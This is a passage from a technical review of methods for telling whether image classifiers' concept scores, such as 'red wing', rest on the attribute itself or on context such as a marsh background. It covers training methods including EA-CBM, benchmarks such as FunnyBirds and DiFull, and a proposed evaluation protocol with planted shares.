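Stripes now seem to make a difference of almost 49 percentage points in both columns, although they have no effect on the classifier. More data would only make this false result more certain. The test result is correct in that the output does depend on stripes given the grass score, but the researcher wanted to hold the grass itself fixed.

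The error is worse when an attribute's score depends on context. If a model gives a high "striped" score to anything on grass, a class predictor that uses this score depends on it. A conditional test that omits grass from its list of attributes will then find "striped" important and support the explanation "zebra, because of the stripes", even though no stripes contributed. If the list includes grass, the two scores may rarely differ, and the test may find neither important. Human annotations avoid this problem, but the CUB annotations contain many errors of their own.

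The conditional test also needs a good estimate of how an attribute varies when the others are fixed. Teneggi and Sulam estimate this from training images, giving more weight to those whose other scores are similar to the tested image's. They chose weights that make each estimate equivalent to using 2,000 images, and note that a larger number weakens the conditioning. The Imagenette training set, which they also used, has only 9,469 images, so each estimate uses the equivalent of about a fifth of it. If the conditioning is lost entirely, the replacement for "striped" does not depend on grass at all. The gambler then wins 45 percent of rounds and loses 5 percent, and typically rejects a true null hypothesis after about 20 images.

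*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) identifies errors in such estimates as a key source of false positives in a widely used family of conditional tests. It also cites a proof that no test can control false positives for every distribution and still have useful power to detect real dependence. The betting test's 5 percent guarantee therefore holds only if the replacement scores come from the right distribution.

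## Training a model to use the attribute's own evidence

If a model computes its "striped" score from the grass, no statistical test can turn that score into a measure of stripes. Some researchers therefore change how the model learns, so that it computes the score from the stripes. Early methods controlled which image features an attribute classifier could use, while the most recent ones train it on marked attribute regions.

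### Early attempts to separate features

Farhadi, Endres and colleagues warned in *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009) that a "wheel" classifier trained on cars, buses and trains might learn to detect metal, because metal surrounded every wheel in the training images. Such a classifier would fail on a wooden carriage. To avoid this, they compared cars with visible wheels to cars without visible wheels, since both show metal. Within each class, they trained a classifier with a penalty that sets most feature weights to zero, and kept the features with nonzero weights. They pooled these features across classes and trained one "wheel" classifier on them.

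In a test on new kinds of objects, the actual correlation between wheels and metal was only 0.17. The correlation between the predictions for "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.56 with all features and 0.28 with the selected features. Selecting features also raised the accuracy of reports of unexpected attributes, such as skin on a motorbike, from 24.5 to 47.3 percent. The method assumes that the attribute varies within a class while its usual context stays the same, and it needs image-level labels.

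Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, objected that attribute and context may also vary together within a class, especially in small samples. They trained all attributes jointly and sorted them into groups, such as colours, textures and shapes. To the classification loss they added a penalty:

penalty = λ × Σ_d Σ_l √( Σ_{a in group l} w_{d,a}² )

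Here w_{d,a} is the weight of feature d in the classifier for attribute a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two attributes each give a feature a weight of 1, they add √2 ≈ 1.41 to the sum when they are in the same group and 2 when they are in different groups. The penalty is therefore smaller when "brown" and "red" share a colour feature than when "brown" and "furry" do, which discourages attributes in different groups from using the same features.

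On a set of everyday objects, the method did better than ordinary classifiers on images that break the pattern of their class, such as a cat with hidden ears. Its mean average precision (mAP) on these images was 0.332, against 0.285 for the ordinary classifiers. mAP measures how well scores rank images with an attribute above images without it. On all test images from the training classes, the method did worse, at 0.302 against 0.377. Both results make sense if the ordinary classifiers used context.

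The competition only helps if unrelated attributes depend on different features. That was plausible in 2014, when researchers built colour and texture features by hand, but a deep network may mix the two in every feature. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) applied the penalty to deep features of animal photographs. For attributes without their usual context, the penalised classifier reached an mAP of 18.4 percent, slightly below the 19.4 percent of an ordinary classifier.

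Singh and colleagues' own method has part of the network learn from images where an object appears without its usual context. In one of their datasets, skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in only 29. They split the network's last feature vector into two random halves. For images of skis without a person, they replaced the second half with its recent average, so that only the first half could learn from these images. They also gave these images extra weight. All other images trained both halves.

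For the 20 categories most dependent on context, mAP rose from 24.5 to 28.8 percent on images without the usual context and stayed at about 66 percent on images with it. The gain for animal attributes was smaller, from 19.4 to 20.8 percent. The method needs at least a few training images without the usual context. It also keeps both halves active at test time, so context can still raise a score. This suits Singh and colleagues, who wanted accuracy with and without context, but it means the score does not reliably show whether an attribute is visible.

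### ProtoCBM: prototypes without region annotations

These methods choose among features without controlling where in the image the features come from. ProtoCBM, which Huang and colleagues built alongside their benchmark for the CTS, ties attribute scores to positions. An ordinary CBM averages its feature map over the whole image before predicting attributes, and they suspect that this mixing lets attributes learn from the wrong regions. ProtoCBM instead learns 2,000 prototypes, vectors that are meant to represent object parts. It compares each prototype p_j with the features z(u, v) in every cell of the map and keeps the best match:

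a_j = max over (u, v) of sim(z(u, v), p_j)

A linear layer turns these 2,000 values into attribute scores. To map an attribute, Huang and colleagues average the similarity maps of its ten most important prototypes.

Such a map is only useful if the features in a cell describe the image at that position. Two additional modules encourage this, and another affects which regions the attributes use:

- Cross-layer alignment uses an early layer, which is closer to the pixels, as a guide. It computes the similarity φ between every pair of cells and penalises ‖φ(last layer) − φ(early layer)‖².
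- Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the image x and requires the feature map f to change in the same way, by penalising ‖f(flipped x) − flipped f(x)‖².
- Prediction alignment computes the centre k_c of each attribute's map. It penalises the squared distance ‖k_c − k_c′‖² between attributes of the same body part and rewards it between attributes of different parts.

With a ResNet18 backbone, the ordinary CBM had a CTS of 22.6 percent and the prototypes alone reached 44.6. Cross-layer alignment raised this to 51.2, prediction alignment to 57.6 and cross-image alignment to 62.8. Accuracy was no lower than the ordinary CBM's.

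But none of the three modules ties an attribute to its own part. Prediction alignment requires a list of which attributes belong together, but not where they are located. Its loss would be the same if all wing attributes were predicted from the head and all head attributes from the wing. Cross-image alignment does not make features local either. If a feature in the wing's cell encodes the head, it moves with the wing when the image is flipped, and the loss stays at zero. The attribute labels have to rule out these solutions, and class-level labels do so poorly.

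ProtoCBM's advantage also seems to depend on the setup. When Yan and colleagues retrained it with CLIP's large vision transformer as the backbone, its CTS on CUB was 27.6 percent, lower than most ordinary CBMs in the same comparison. They also used Grad-CAM instead of ProtoCBM's own maps, so the backbone may not be the only reason for the lower score.

### How EA-CBM learns from marked regions

The evidence-aligned concept bottleneck model (EA-CBM), which Yan and colleagues introduced, trains on the attribute regions themselves. Its backbone, the same CLIP transformer, divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and computes a feature vector F(p) for each cell p. Each attribute c has a filter w_c and an offset b_c:

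e_c(p) = w_c · F(p) + b_c

z_c = average of e_c(p) over all cells

The values e_c(p) form the evidence map, and their average z_c is the attribute score in log odds. A linear classifier predicts the class from these scores. Because the model computes the score from the map, training that changes the map also changes the score.

The model has the usual losses for attributes and classes, plus three that use regions. The matching loss associates the look of a region with the right attribute. Let r_c be the average feature vector inside the region. Then

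L_match = −log [ exp(cos(r_c, w_c)/0.12) / Σ_d exp(cos(r_c, w_d)/0.12) ]

where d runs over all attributes with a label for this image. Suppose the features of a red wing have a cosine of 0.5 with the "red wing" filter and 0.3 with the only competitor, "black head". The loss is then 0.17, but it would be 1.84 if the two cosines were swapped. One flaw is that several correct attributes can share a region. The colour and the pattern of a wing compete in this loss, although both are visible there.

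Matching does not stop the "red wing" filter from responding elsewhere too. The grounding loss addresses this, using the evidence without its offset, ẽ_c = e_c − b_c:

L_ground = ½ × [ average inside the region of softplus(−ẽ_c/0.2) + average outside of softplus(ẽ_c/0.2) ]

The function softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u)) is a smooth version of max(0, u), so the loss penalises negative evidence inside the region and positive evidence outside. Averaging the two areas separately gives a bird's eye as much weight as the rest of the picture.

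The removal loss turns a controlled removal test into a training signal. Let T be the drop in z_c when a blurred, noisy patch covers the attribute region, and K the drop when a similar patch covers a control region on the same object. For each control region,

L_removal = softplus(0.25 − (T − K)) + ½ × softplus(0.25 − T) + ½ × smoothL1(K)

The terms reward a score that drops more for the target than for the control, drops a lot for the target, and changes little for the control. (SmoothL1 is K²/2 for changes smaller than 1 and |K| − ½ for larger ones.) If the score drops by 2 for the wing and 0.1 for the control, the loss is 0.26. If the control's drop is 1.9 instead, the loss is 1.55. This trains the model to treat an attribute as a description of the photograph, because a covered red wing should no longer count as a red wing.

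Yan and colleagues train the filters, the last transformer block, and the class predictor together, and keep the earlier blocks fixed. The trained model takes only the image as input.

### Results on six datasets

Yan and colleagues compared EA-CBM with twelve earlier CBMs, all using the same backbone. The PACO-LVIS and Pascal-Part datasets contain objects with marked parts, and MonuMAI contains building facades. The table gives the CTS in percent. In the 5 percent runs, 5 percent of the training images had attribute labels and regions, and the rest had only a class label.

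| Dataset | Best earlier model | EA-CBM | EA-CBM, 5% annotated | EA-CBM without region losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 56.0 | 83.2 | 68.8 | 39.9 |
| Pascal-Part | 59.5 | 89.7 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| MonuMAI | 64.5 | 91.0 | 67.9 | 49.2 |
| FunnyBirds | 88.2 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 33.2 |
| CUB | 56.2 | 98.4 | 85.5 | 17.8 |
| CelebA | 91.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 64.8 |

EA-CBM led the best earlier model by between 8.6 points (on CelebA) and 42.2 points (on CUB). It also had the highest attribute mAP on all six datasets, though by as little as 0.3 points, and its class accuracy was within 1.5 points of the best. On CUB, it named the species correctly in 86.0 percent of images.

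With a different CLIP backbone, a ResNet50 whose last feature map has only 7 by 7 cells, EA-CBM again had the highest CTS on all six datasets and the highest class accuracy on four of them. CUB was the only dataset on which EA-CBM was less accurate than a plain linear classifier on the same backbone, at 54.3 percent against 67.1 percent. Its CTS on CUB was 76.2 percent.

When both attribute labels and regions were limited to 5 percent of the training images (200 photographs for CUB), the model could still locate the attributes but recognised them less well. Attribute mAP fell from 32.0 to 23.0 percent on CUB and from 81.5 to 47.2 percent on MonuMAI. When all training images kept their attribute labels and only the regions were limited to 5 percent, mAP on CUB was 31.9 percent and the CTS was 81.7. A project with a small annotation budget could therefore mark regions on a few images and spend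 the rest on attribute labels.

In PACO-LVIS, Pascal-Part and MonuMAI, the attributes are parts, such as a leg or a type of arch. Locating a leg is close to ordinary object detection. CUB has attributes such as wing colour, so it better tests whether a model can attach a property to the right place.

### Location and dependence are separate properties

Yan and colleagues also trained EA-CBM with every combination of the three region losses. For each version, they hid the attribute region in test images and compared the drop in the score with the average drop from hiding control regions of about the same size on the same object. The table shows the results in percent for four versions on CUB, each from a single run.

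| Region losses in training | CTS | Cases where hiding the region lowers the score more than hiding a control | Attribute mAP | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 66.3 | 32.8 | 86.2 |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 86.1 |
| Removal only | 23.5 | 95.2 | 32.9 | 86.5 |
| All three | 98.4 | 96.1 | 32.0 | 85.9 |

A model trained without region losses has a CTS close to the 16 percent that a random peak would get for a part near the middle of the image. It still predicts attributes and species about as well as the full model, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either.

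The matching and grounding losses move the peak of the map to the right part in almost every image, but they do not change how the score responds when the attribute region is hidden. On its own, the removal loss makes the score depend on the pixels in that region, but the peak stays in the wrong place in most images. On CUB, adding the removal loss to the other two made the average score drop from hiding the region 9.5 times as large and changed the CTS by only 0.2 points.

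A likely explanation is that a transformer's cells exchange information, so a filter can respond at the wing to evidence from the head. The exchange may also carry information about the wing to a background cell, so a score can depend on the wing while its map peaks elsewhere. It also helps that locating parts takes little training. With the whole transformer frozen, training only the filters gave a CTS of 95.5 percent on CUB.

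The size of the effect varies by dataset. On FunnyBirds, without any region loss, hiding the attribute region already lowered the score more than hiding a control region in 92.9 percent of cases, and the full model raised this to 96.4 percent. On PACO-LVIS, the full model reached only 78.2 percent, so in about a fifth of cases hiding a control region lowered the score at least as much as hiding the attribute region.

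### Does EA-CBM use the right evidence?

The large lead in CTS partly reflects what EA-CBM trained on. The matching and grounding losses push the map towards the annotated part, and the CTS is higher when the map peaks near that part. On CUB, training uses squares around the annotated keypoints, and testing uses the keypoints themselves. Most of the twelve earlier models never received any regions. Their lower scores show that models do not learn to locate attributes without such training, but we can infer little from them about which model would do better on evidence that neither had trained on.

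The CTS's generous window does not explain EA-CBM's lead. For regions smaller than 1 percent of the image, where a window that catches nearby peaks helps most, EA-CBM's hit rate was 83.8 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for the best of three earlier models. A more serious limitation is that the CTS considers only images that have the attribute, so a "red wing" filter that peaked on every wing, whatever its colour, would get a perfect score. On CUB, EA-CBM locates attributes almost perfectly, but its attribute mAP is 32.1 percent, where random scores would get roughly 10. Noisy labels account for some of that gap, but the filters may have partly learned to find wings in general rather than red wings.

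The position of the peak also doesn't show how much of the score comes from there. Suppose a wing covers 3 of the 256 cells and each contributes 5, adding 15 to the score. If the evidence in each of the other 253 cells rises by 0.06, the score also rises by about 15, but the peak stays on the wing. The grounding loss discourages positive evidence outside the region, but evidence that rises from −0.16 to −0.10 stays negative and raises the score as much as a rise from 0 to 0.06.

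The removal results are the stronger evidence, because they depend on pixels and include controls. But the removal test resembles the training, although it fills the hidden region with the image's average colour and the training used a mixture of blur and noise. The model could therefore have learned to lower its "red wing" score whenever a smooth patch covers a wing, without using the wing's colour. Repainting the wing brown would test this, because the wing would stay visible and only its colour would change.

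A score that depends on the right region may still carry information beyond the attribute it is named for. EA-CBM's species accuracy on CUB is far above the 37.5 percent that Saralajew and colleagues reached from image-level labels alone. Some of the difference may come from using 312 attributes instead of 112 and from averaging out the workers' mistakes. But EA-CBM also passes unrounded scores to its class predictor and lets class errors train the filters, both of which are known to let class information into the scores. Removing all the region losses changed species accuracy by only 0.3 points, so these losses apparently don't keep that information out.

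### Guarantees from the architecture

A training loss makes a model more likely to use the right evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do so on a new photograph. Some architectures do provide guarantees, though these differ from one architecture to another.

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) ties each attribute to a fixed body part. The model computes one vector for each of 12 parts, as a weighted average of image features from a frozen transformer. A fixed table determines which vector each attribute uses, so the score for a wing's colour depends only on the wing vector. Another recent design, DOT-CBM, instead learns how to match attributes with image patches, and any attribute may draw on any patch.

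The routing alone does not make the "wing" vector describe the wing, so a further loss pulls the centre of each part's weights towards the annotated keypoint. With keypoints on less than 1 percent of the training images, location improved by about three quarters as much as it did with keypoints on all images, and species accuracy stayed within a point of the fully supervised model. The smallest share tested was 0.5 percent, or about 27 photographs.

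Ramachandram guarantees that changing any other part's vector leaves the attribute score unchanged. The guarantee does not cover changes to pixels, because the transformer has already mixed information from the whole image. Repainting the head could change the features at the wing, and therefore the wing vector. A BagNet backbone would limit this influence to nearby pixels, but would probably reduce accuracy.

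A method can guarantee which pixels affect a prediction only if it cuts up the image before the network computes its features. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation network to extract each part and black out the rest of the image. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototype images and gives it the attributes of the prototypes it resembles. The blacked-out pixels can affect the prediction for that part only through the outline that the segmentation network produced. The method needs attribute labels and either annotated masks or a pretrained segmentation network.

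Users can also inspect and correct the prototypes. After training on deliberately noisy labels for coloured digits, removing the wrong prototypes raised attribute accuracy from 92.9 to 96.9 percent. But one prototype can carry several attributes, such as bangs, blond hair and wavy hair. A part that matches this prototype because of its blond colour may also be labelled "wavy hair", so correlations between attributes within a part remain. On CUB, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as a single part, so nothing was hidden and the guarantee ruled nothing out.

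Yan and colleagues trained a version of this model with region masks and ran their removal test on it. The extra drop from hiding the attribute region, divided by the average change from hiding a control, was larger than in EA-CBM on three of the six datasets (2.19 against 1.39 on PACO-LVIS, for example). EA-CBM was more consistent, since the attribute region mattered more than the control in a larger share of cases on every dataset.

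Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, need no human attribute labels or masks. CLIP chooses likely attributes for an image, and two other pretrained networks find and outline matching regions. The model computes attribute scores for each region separately, with the rest of the image masked. The class score is then an exact sum:

class score = Σ_i α_i × g_i

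Here g_i is the evidence for the class from the attributes in region i, and α_i is the region's weight. An explanation that lists these terms leaves nothing out of the sum, so the guarantee covers the link from attributes to class. However, the weights add up to 1, so removing one region also changes the weights of the others. The link from image to attribute is weaker, because the model learns its attribute scores from CLIP's, which can be wrong about what a region shows.

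This design can still use context. If a marsh is among the regions, it can contribute to "red-winged blackbird", but the explanation lists it as a separate region with its own attributes. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Eisenberg and colleagues reached 72.0 percent accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 65.1 percent for the best earlier CBM they tested. Some methods that offer no such explanations scored higher.

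## Checking a separation method against a known answer

A method that separates direct from contextual evidence can be wrong. If a saliency map traces a "red wing" score to the marsh, either the model used the marsh or the map is mistaken, and it is impossible to tell which from the map alone. Researchers therefore test such methods on models they built or trained to use particular evidence, so that they already know the correct answer.

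### Why attribute masks are not enough

A mask marking an attribute in a photograph records only where the attribute is, and the model may have used something else. Counting how often a method traces the "red wing" score to the marked wing is therefore a simpler test, but an unreliable one. If a model used only the marsh, a method that always pointed to the wing would get a perfect result, and one that correctly pointed to the marsh would fail. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) makes the same objection to tests that use boxes around objects, which assume that a network ignores everything outside the box.

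| Dataset | What annotators marked | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| PACO | Outlines of objects and their parts, with colours, patterns and materials | Control over which attributes and scenes occur together |
| Pascal-Part | Outlines of the parts of animals, vehicles and other objects | Colours, patterns and other properties of the parts |
| MonuMAI | Boxes around architectural elements on facades | Elements that vary independently of the building's style |
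| CelebA masks | Outlines of facial features, hair and accessories | A region for each attribute, since some, such as "young", have no clear place |
| RIVAL10 | Outlines of objects and of 18 attributes in ten broad classes | Closely related classes, such as similar species of bird |

These datasets are useful for training on attribute regions and for placing the masks in a removal test, but none of them records what a model used or pairs a photograph with a copy in which only the attribute differs. A high CTS on them, like EA-CBM's, therefore means only that the model's maps match the annotations.

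### Regions that cannot affect the score

Rao and colleagues make part of the answer known by cutting connections inside the network. Their test, DiFull, works as follows:

1. Arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid. Two of them, in opposite corners, show the same class.
2. Run each photograph through the convolutional layers separately.
3. Give each photograph its own classification head, so that nothing else in the grid can affect that head's score.
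4. Apply a saliency method to the score from one head and map the result over the whole grid.

The localisation score is the fraction of the map's positive evidence across the grid that falls in the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25.

On VGG11 and ResNet18 networks, Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one of them could influence the class score. (A map that split its evidence equally between them would score 0.5.) Grad-CAM did this because it averages gradients, which also caused its error in the blind strip experiment. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, did not have this problem. Methods based on pixel gradients were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero.

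However, a good result on DiFull is weak evidence. When Rao and colleagues left the grid connected, the same gradient methods placed nearly as much positive evidence outside the correct photograph as inside it. Some of that outside evidence may have been genuine, since a connected network can respond to one dog's fur when it scores another breed in the opposite corner. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that DiFull cannot check how a map divides the evidence within the correct photograph. It can detect when a method credits a marsh the network never received, but not when a method confuses a bird's wing with its head.

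### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) build birds from separate parts. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and made 50 of these into species. A program renders each bird's parts on a neutral body, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoint. It can also render the same scene without the beak or the tail, so removing a part leaves no black patch.

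A bird without a tail would be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed random parts from half of the training images. For these images, they counted every species with all the remaining parts as a correct answer.

The known answer for a part is the fall in the class score when the program removes it. A saliency method gets its own importance value for each part by adding up the map over the part's pixels. The correctness score compares the two rankings:

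correctness = ½ + ½ × average ρ

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the two sets of five values in one image. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores 0, and an unrelated one averages 0.5.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| RISE (hides random regions) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
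| Input × gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The best value across the 24 network-method pairs was 0.79, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.58. The methods were better at finding which parts mattered than at ranking them. The results also depended heavily on the network. Grad-CAM was fairly good on VGG16 but barely better than an unrelated ranking on ResNet50, so success on one network is little reason to trust a method on another.

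The backgrounds in FunnyBirds carry no information about the species, so the scene provides no contextual evidence, but a bird's other parts can. Beaks, eyes, feet and wings come in only 288 combinations, so for most of the 50 species those four parts determine the tail. A "red tail" score trained on these birds could therefore come from the beak. The published benchmark removes parts to test explanations of class scores, and the same removals would reveal whether an attribute score depends on other parts.

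Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time treats them as if the model processed each separately. Two parts that carry the same information can therefore both seem unimportant, as in other removal tests.

### Models built to rely on a chosen attribute

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of 130 models built to rely on attributes chosen in advance. The benchmark covers 18 types of reliance, such as a bus detector that prefers red buses and a bird detector that prefers beaches. Each model combines two existing networks. The first detects the object, and if it finds nothing, the model returns a low random score. Otherwise, the second checks whether the chosen condition holds. If it does, the model returns the full detection score, and if not, it multiplies that score by a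 number below one. With a detection score of 0.8 and a multiplier of 0.1, a bird on a beach gets 0.8 and a bird in a forest gets 0.08.

(The strength of the reliance is a parameter α. The paper describes α as the multiplier but also calls α = 0.9 a stronger reliance than α = 0.5, which fits only if the multiplier is really 1 − α.)

The method under test is a language model agent that forms hypotheses, generates and edits images to test them, and then describes the reliance in words. It checks its description on new images and starts again if the description predicts their scores badly. Li and colleagues measure success in two ways. For the predictiveness score, they take ten generated images that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low, and count how many score as predicted. They also have a language model judge which of two descriptions is closer to the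 true one.

The agent's descriptions became more predictive as it revised them, and ended up more predictive than those from three methods that don't revise. When reliance was strong, the judge preferred the agent's descriptions in 59 to 62 percent of comparisons with those methods, where 50 percent would mean no preference. In ten extra models with two conditions each, the agent found both conditions in 80 percent of the models that required both, but in only 20 percent of those where either one was enough. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops looking after it finds one sufficient condition. They built it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so an agent built on a current model might well do better.

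A description can get a high predictiveness score and still be wrong. If every generated beach includes the sea, "prefers birds near the sea" predicts the scores as well as "prefers birds on beaches". The judge is the better test here because it compares the description with the planted condition.

The planted condition is also not fully certain, because the network that checks for a red bus is an ordinary trained model and may itself respond to a London street. Li and colleagues therefore know which named condition controls each model, but not which pixels do. Because a simple rule joins the two networks, the benchmark provides little evidence about methods that search for attribute directions inside a single network.

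### A generator with a known labelling rule

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) offers more control over the data. It counts 123 papers on CBMs since 2020, 72 of which used CUB despite its noisy labels. Its generator draws 7,680 different robots from nine body parts, including ten types of foot and six types of hand. A known formula gives the probability, based on these parts, that a robot is a "Glorp" rather than a "Drent".

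Users can vary the correlation between an attribute and other parts by choosing how often the generator produces each robot. For example, antennae could accompany round heads in 50, 90 or 100 percent of the images. The published experiments don't vary this correlation and change only how often each type of foot appears. The paper also doesn't describe any control over the scene, and the robots' colours carry no information about the label. To create a counterpart to the marsh, a user would have to add backgrounds.

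At 32 by 32 pixels, the resolution of the main experiments, the attribute predictors detect the robots' knees no better than chance. This accidental limitation would be useful for testing contextual evidence. If a user correlated knees with antennae, any above-chance accuracy on knees would almost certainly come from context.

The experiments concern the link from attributes to class. Skirzyński and colleagues corrected a model's attribute scores with the model's own answers, rounded to "present" or "absent". This added no new information, yet it lowered the accuracy of a label-free CBM by 11.3 percentage points on the corrected robots, almost as much as the 14.7 points lost when they used the true values. The model had depended on fine differences between scores, which is leakage. We can't tell from the known formula which pixels those differences came from.

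### Checking the measure as well as the method

A benchmark also needs a measure of success that works, and some published measures do not. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) test measures of faithfulness for methods that find directions in a network without attribute labels and give each direction an importance for each class. They use three explanations whose correct ranking is obvious. The first is perfect because it copies the weights of the network's last layer, the second keeps the same directions but makes their importances random, and the third is entirely random.

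The table shows two earlier measures, each introduced with the method it is named after, and Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF. The earlier measures are the percentage of images in which the class reconstructed from the explanation matches the network's. SURF predicts each class score by summing importance × presence over all directions. Its error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual class probabilities, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

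| Explanation | ICE measure (higher is better) | ConceptSHAP measure (higher is better) | SURF error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 9.0 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100 | 9.0 | 0.862 |
| Entirely random | 3.3 | 97.6 | 0.883 |

The ICE measure cannot detect random importances because it does not use them. The ConceptSHAP measure trains an extra network to reconstruct the activations, and gives the random explanation a far better score than the perfect one. Only SURF scores the perfect explanation better than the random one. When Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven existing methods on an object classification task, the errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.932. One method with an error of 0.628 still matched the network's class in 98.9 percent of images.

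Kumar and Ahuja reject all removal-based measures because it is unclear how to delete a concept without affecting others, and because the altered input may be unlike anything the network has learned to handle. This objection is weaker for FunnyBirds, where training includes the removals. SURF covers only the step from the last layer's activations to the class scores, so an explanation could have zero error under SURF even if its "red wing" direction is partly a marsh direction.

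### A protocol with planted shares

None of these benchmarks trains ordinary networks to use an attribute and its context in known proportions. The following proposal would do so by combining their strengths with the crossed design used for substitution tests:

1. Render birds with a red or brown wing in a marsh or on a beach, with all four combinations equally common and everything else random.
2. Train three networks of the same design, each with one output called "red wing". The direct model learns the colour of the wing. The context model learns to give a high score to marshes. The mixed model learns target probabilities that depend on both.
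3. Render new scenes in which only the wing or only the setting changes, and measure how far each score moves. If training has missed its target, these measured effects replace the intended ones as the known answer.
4. Add control edits, such as moving a cloud or passing an image through the editing software unchanged. Any response to them is a disturbance.
5. Ask people who have not seen the scores whether the wing's colour is clear and whether anything else has changed, and discard the images that fail.
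6. Give each separation method the networks and images, but not the renderer, and compare its estimates with the known shares.

The equal combinations ensure that the training data do not leave open which of the two a network learns.

Mistakes in the human checks matter most when they correlate with the context. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly shows that an attribute predictor trained on imperfect labels is still optimal for the true labels if the label errors are, on average, uncorrelated with the network's activations. If people tended to report a red wing whenever they saw a marsh, their errors would correlate with the activations, because the activations encode the marsh.

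Suppose the three trained models give these "red wing" scores (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Image | Direct model | Mixed model | Context model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing, marsh | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Red wing, beach | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Brown wing, marsh | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Brown wing, beach | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The models agree completely on the two combinations that are common in nature. In log odds, the mixed model's scores are 2.0, −0.8, 0.8 and −2.0. Changing the wing shifts the score by 1.2 in either setting, and changing the setting shifts it by 2.8 with either wing. Because the two effects add, the direct share has a clear meaning. It is the wing's effect as a fraction of the total, 1.2/(1.2 + 2.8) = 0.30. The direct share is 1 for the direct model and 0 for the context model.

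A method's error on a model is the distance between its estimate and the planted share. The recovery score compares these errors with those of the best constant answer:

recovery = 1 − (sum of the method's errors) / (sum of errors for the best constant answer)

The best constant answer here is 0.30. Its errors are 0.70, 0 and 0.30, which add up to 1. A method that recovers every share scores 1, and a method that does no better than the constant answer scores 0.

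| Method | Direct model | Mixed model | Context model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted share | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Map that always favours the wing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Removal without a control | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Removal with a control | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Comparison of averages, balanced images | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Comparison of averages, correlated images | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.07 |

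The map that always favours the wing has the worst recovery, although it would do best on a dataset with attribute masks.

The removal tests start from the red wing in the marsh and hide either the wing or the marsh. Hiding either one removes its evidence, but every mask also disturbs the network, which lowers the log odds by a further 0.5. For the context model, hiding the wing therefore lowers the log odds by 0.5 and hiding the marsh lowers them by 2.5, which gives a direct share of 0.5/3.0 = 0.17 instead of 0. Subtracting the effect of a control mask on an irrelevant area corrects most of this error, even if that effect is measured as 0.4 instead of 0.5.

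The last method compares the average log odds of red and brown wings, then those of marshes and beaches, without holding anything fixed. It works perfectly on balanced images, but it can hardly distinguish the three models when 90 percent of red wings are in marshes and 90 percent of brown ones are on beaches. The networks are the same in both rows, so a benchmark should test every method on both types of image set and require the same answer.

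A fuller version would repeat the test with the colour of the head in place of the setting, since a method may separate a bird from its background but not a wing from a head. It should also include a model that gives a high score to any image with a red wing or a marsh. No single share describes that model, and the correct answer is that either kind of evidence is enough. The agent that Li and colleagues tested usually missed this pattern.

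### From planted models to ordinary ones

If a method cannot tell a planted model that detects only wings from one that detects only marsh in clean rendered images, there is little reason to trust it on photographs, where the evidence overlaps and nobody has a complete list of the context. Success shows only that the method can work when the evidence comes from two known sources whose effects are additive.

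Training on balanced images may also make the task easier than it is in practice. It requires the network to treat wings and marshes as unrelated, which favors representing them separately. An ordinary network learns from photographs in which they occur together, and may represent both along much the same direction. Methods that rely on such directions could therefore do well on planted models and badly on ordinary ones. Using the same pretrained backbone as the model of interest, or pasting real birds onto real backgrounds, would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

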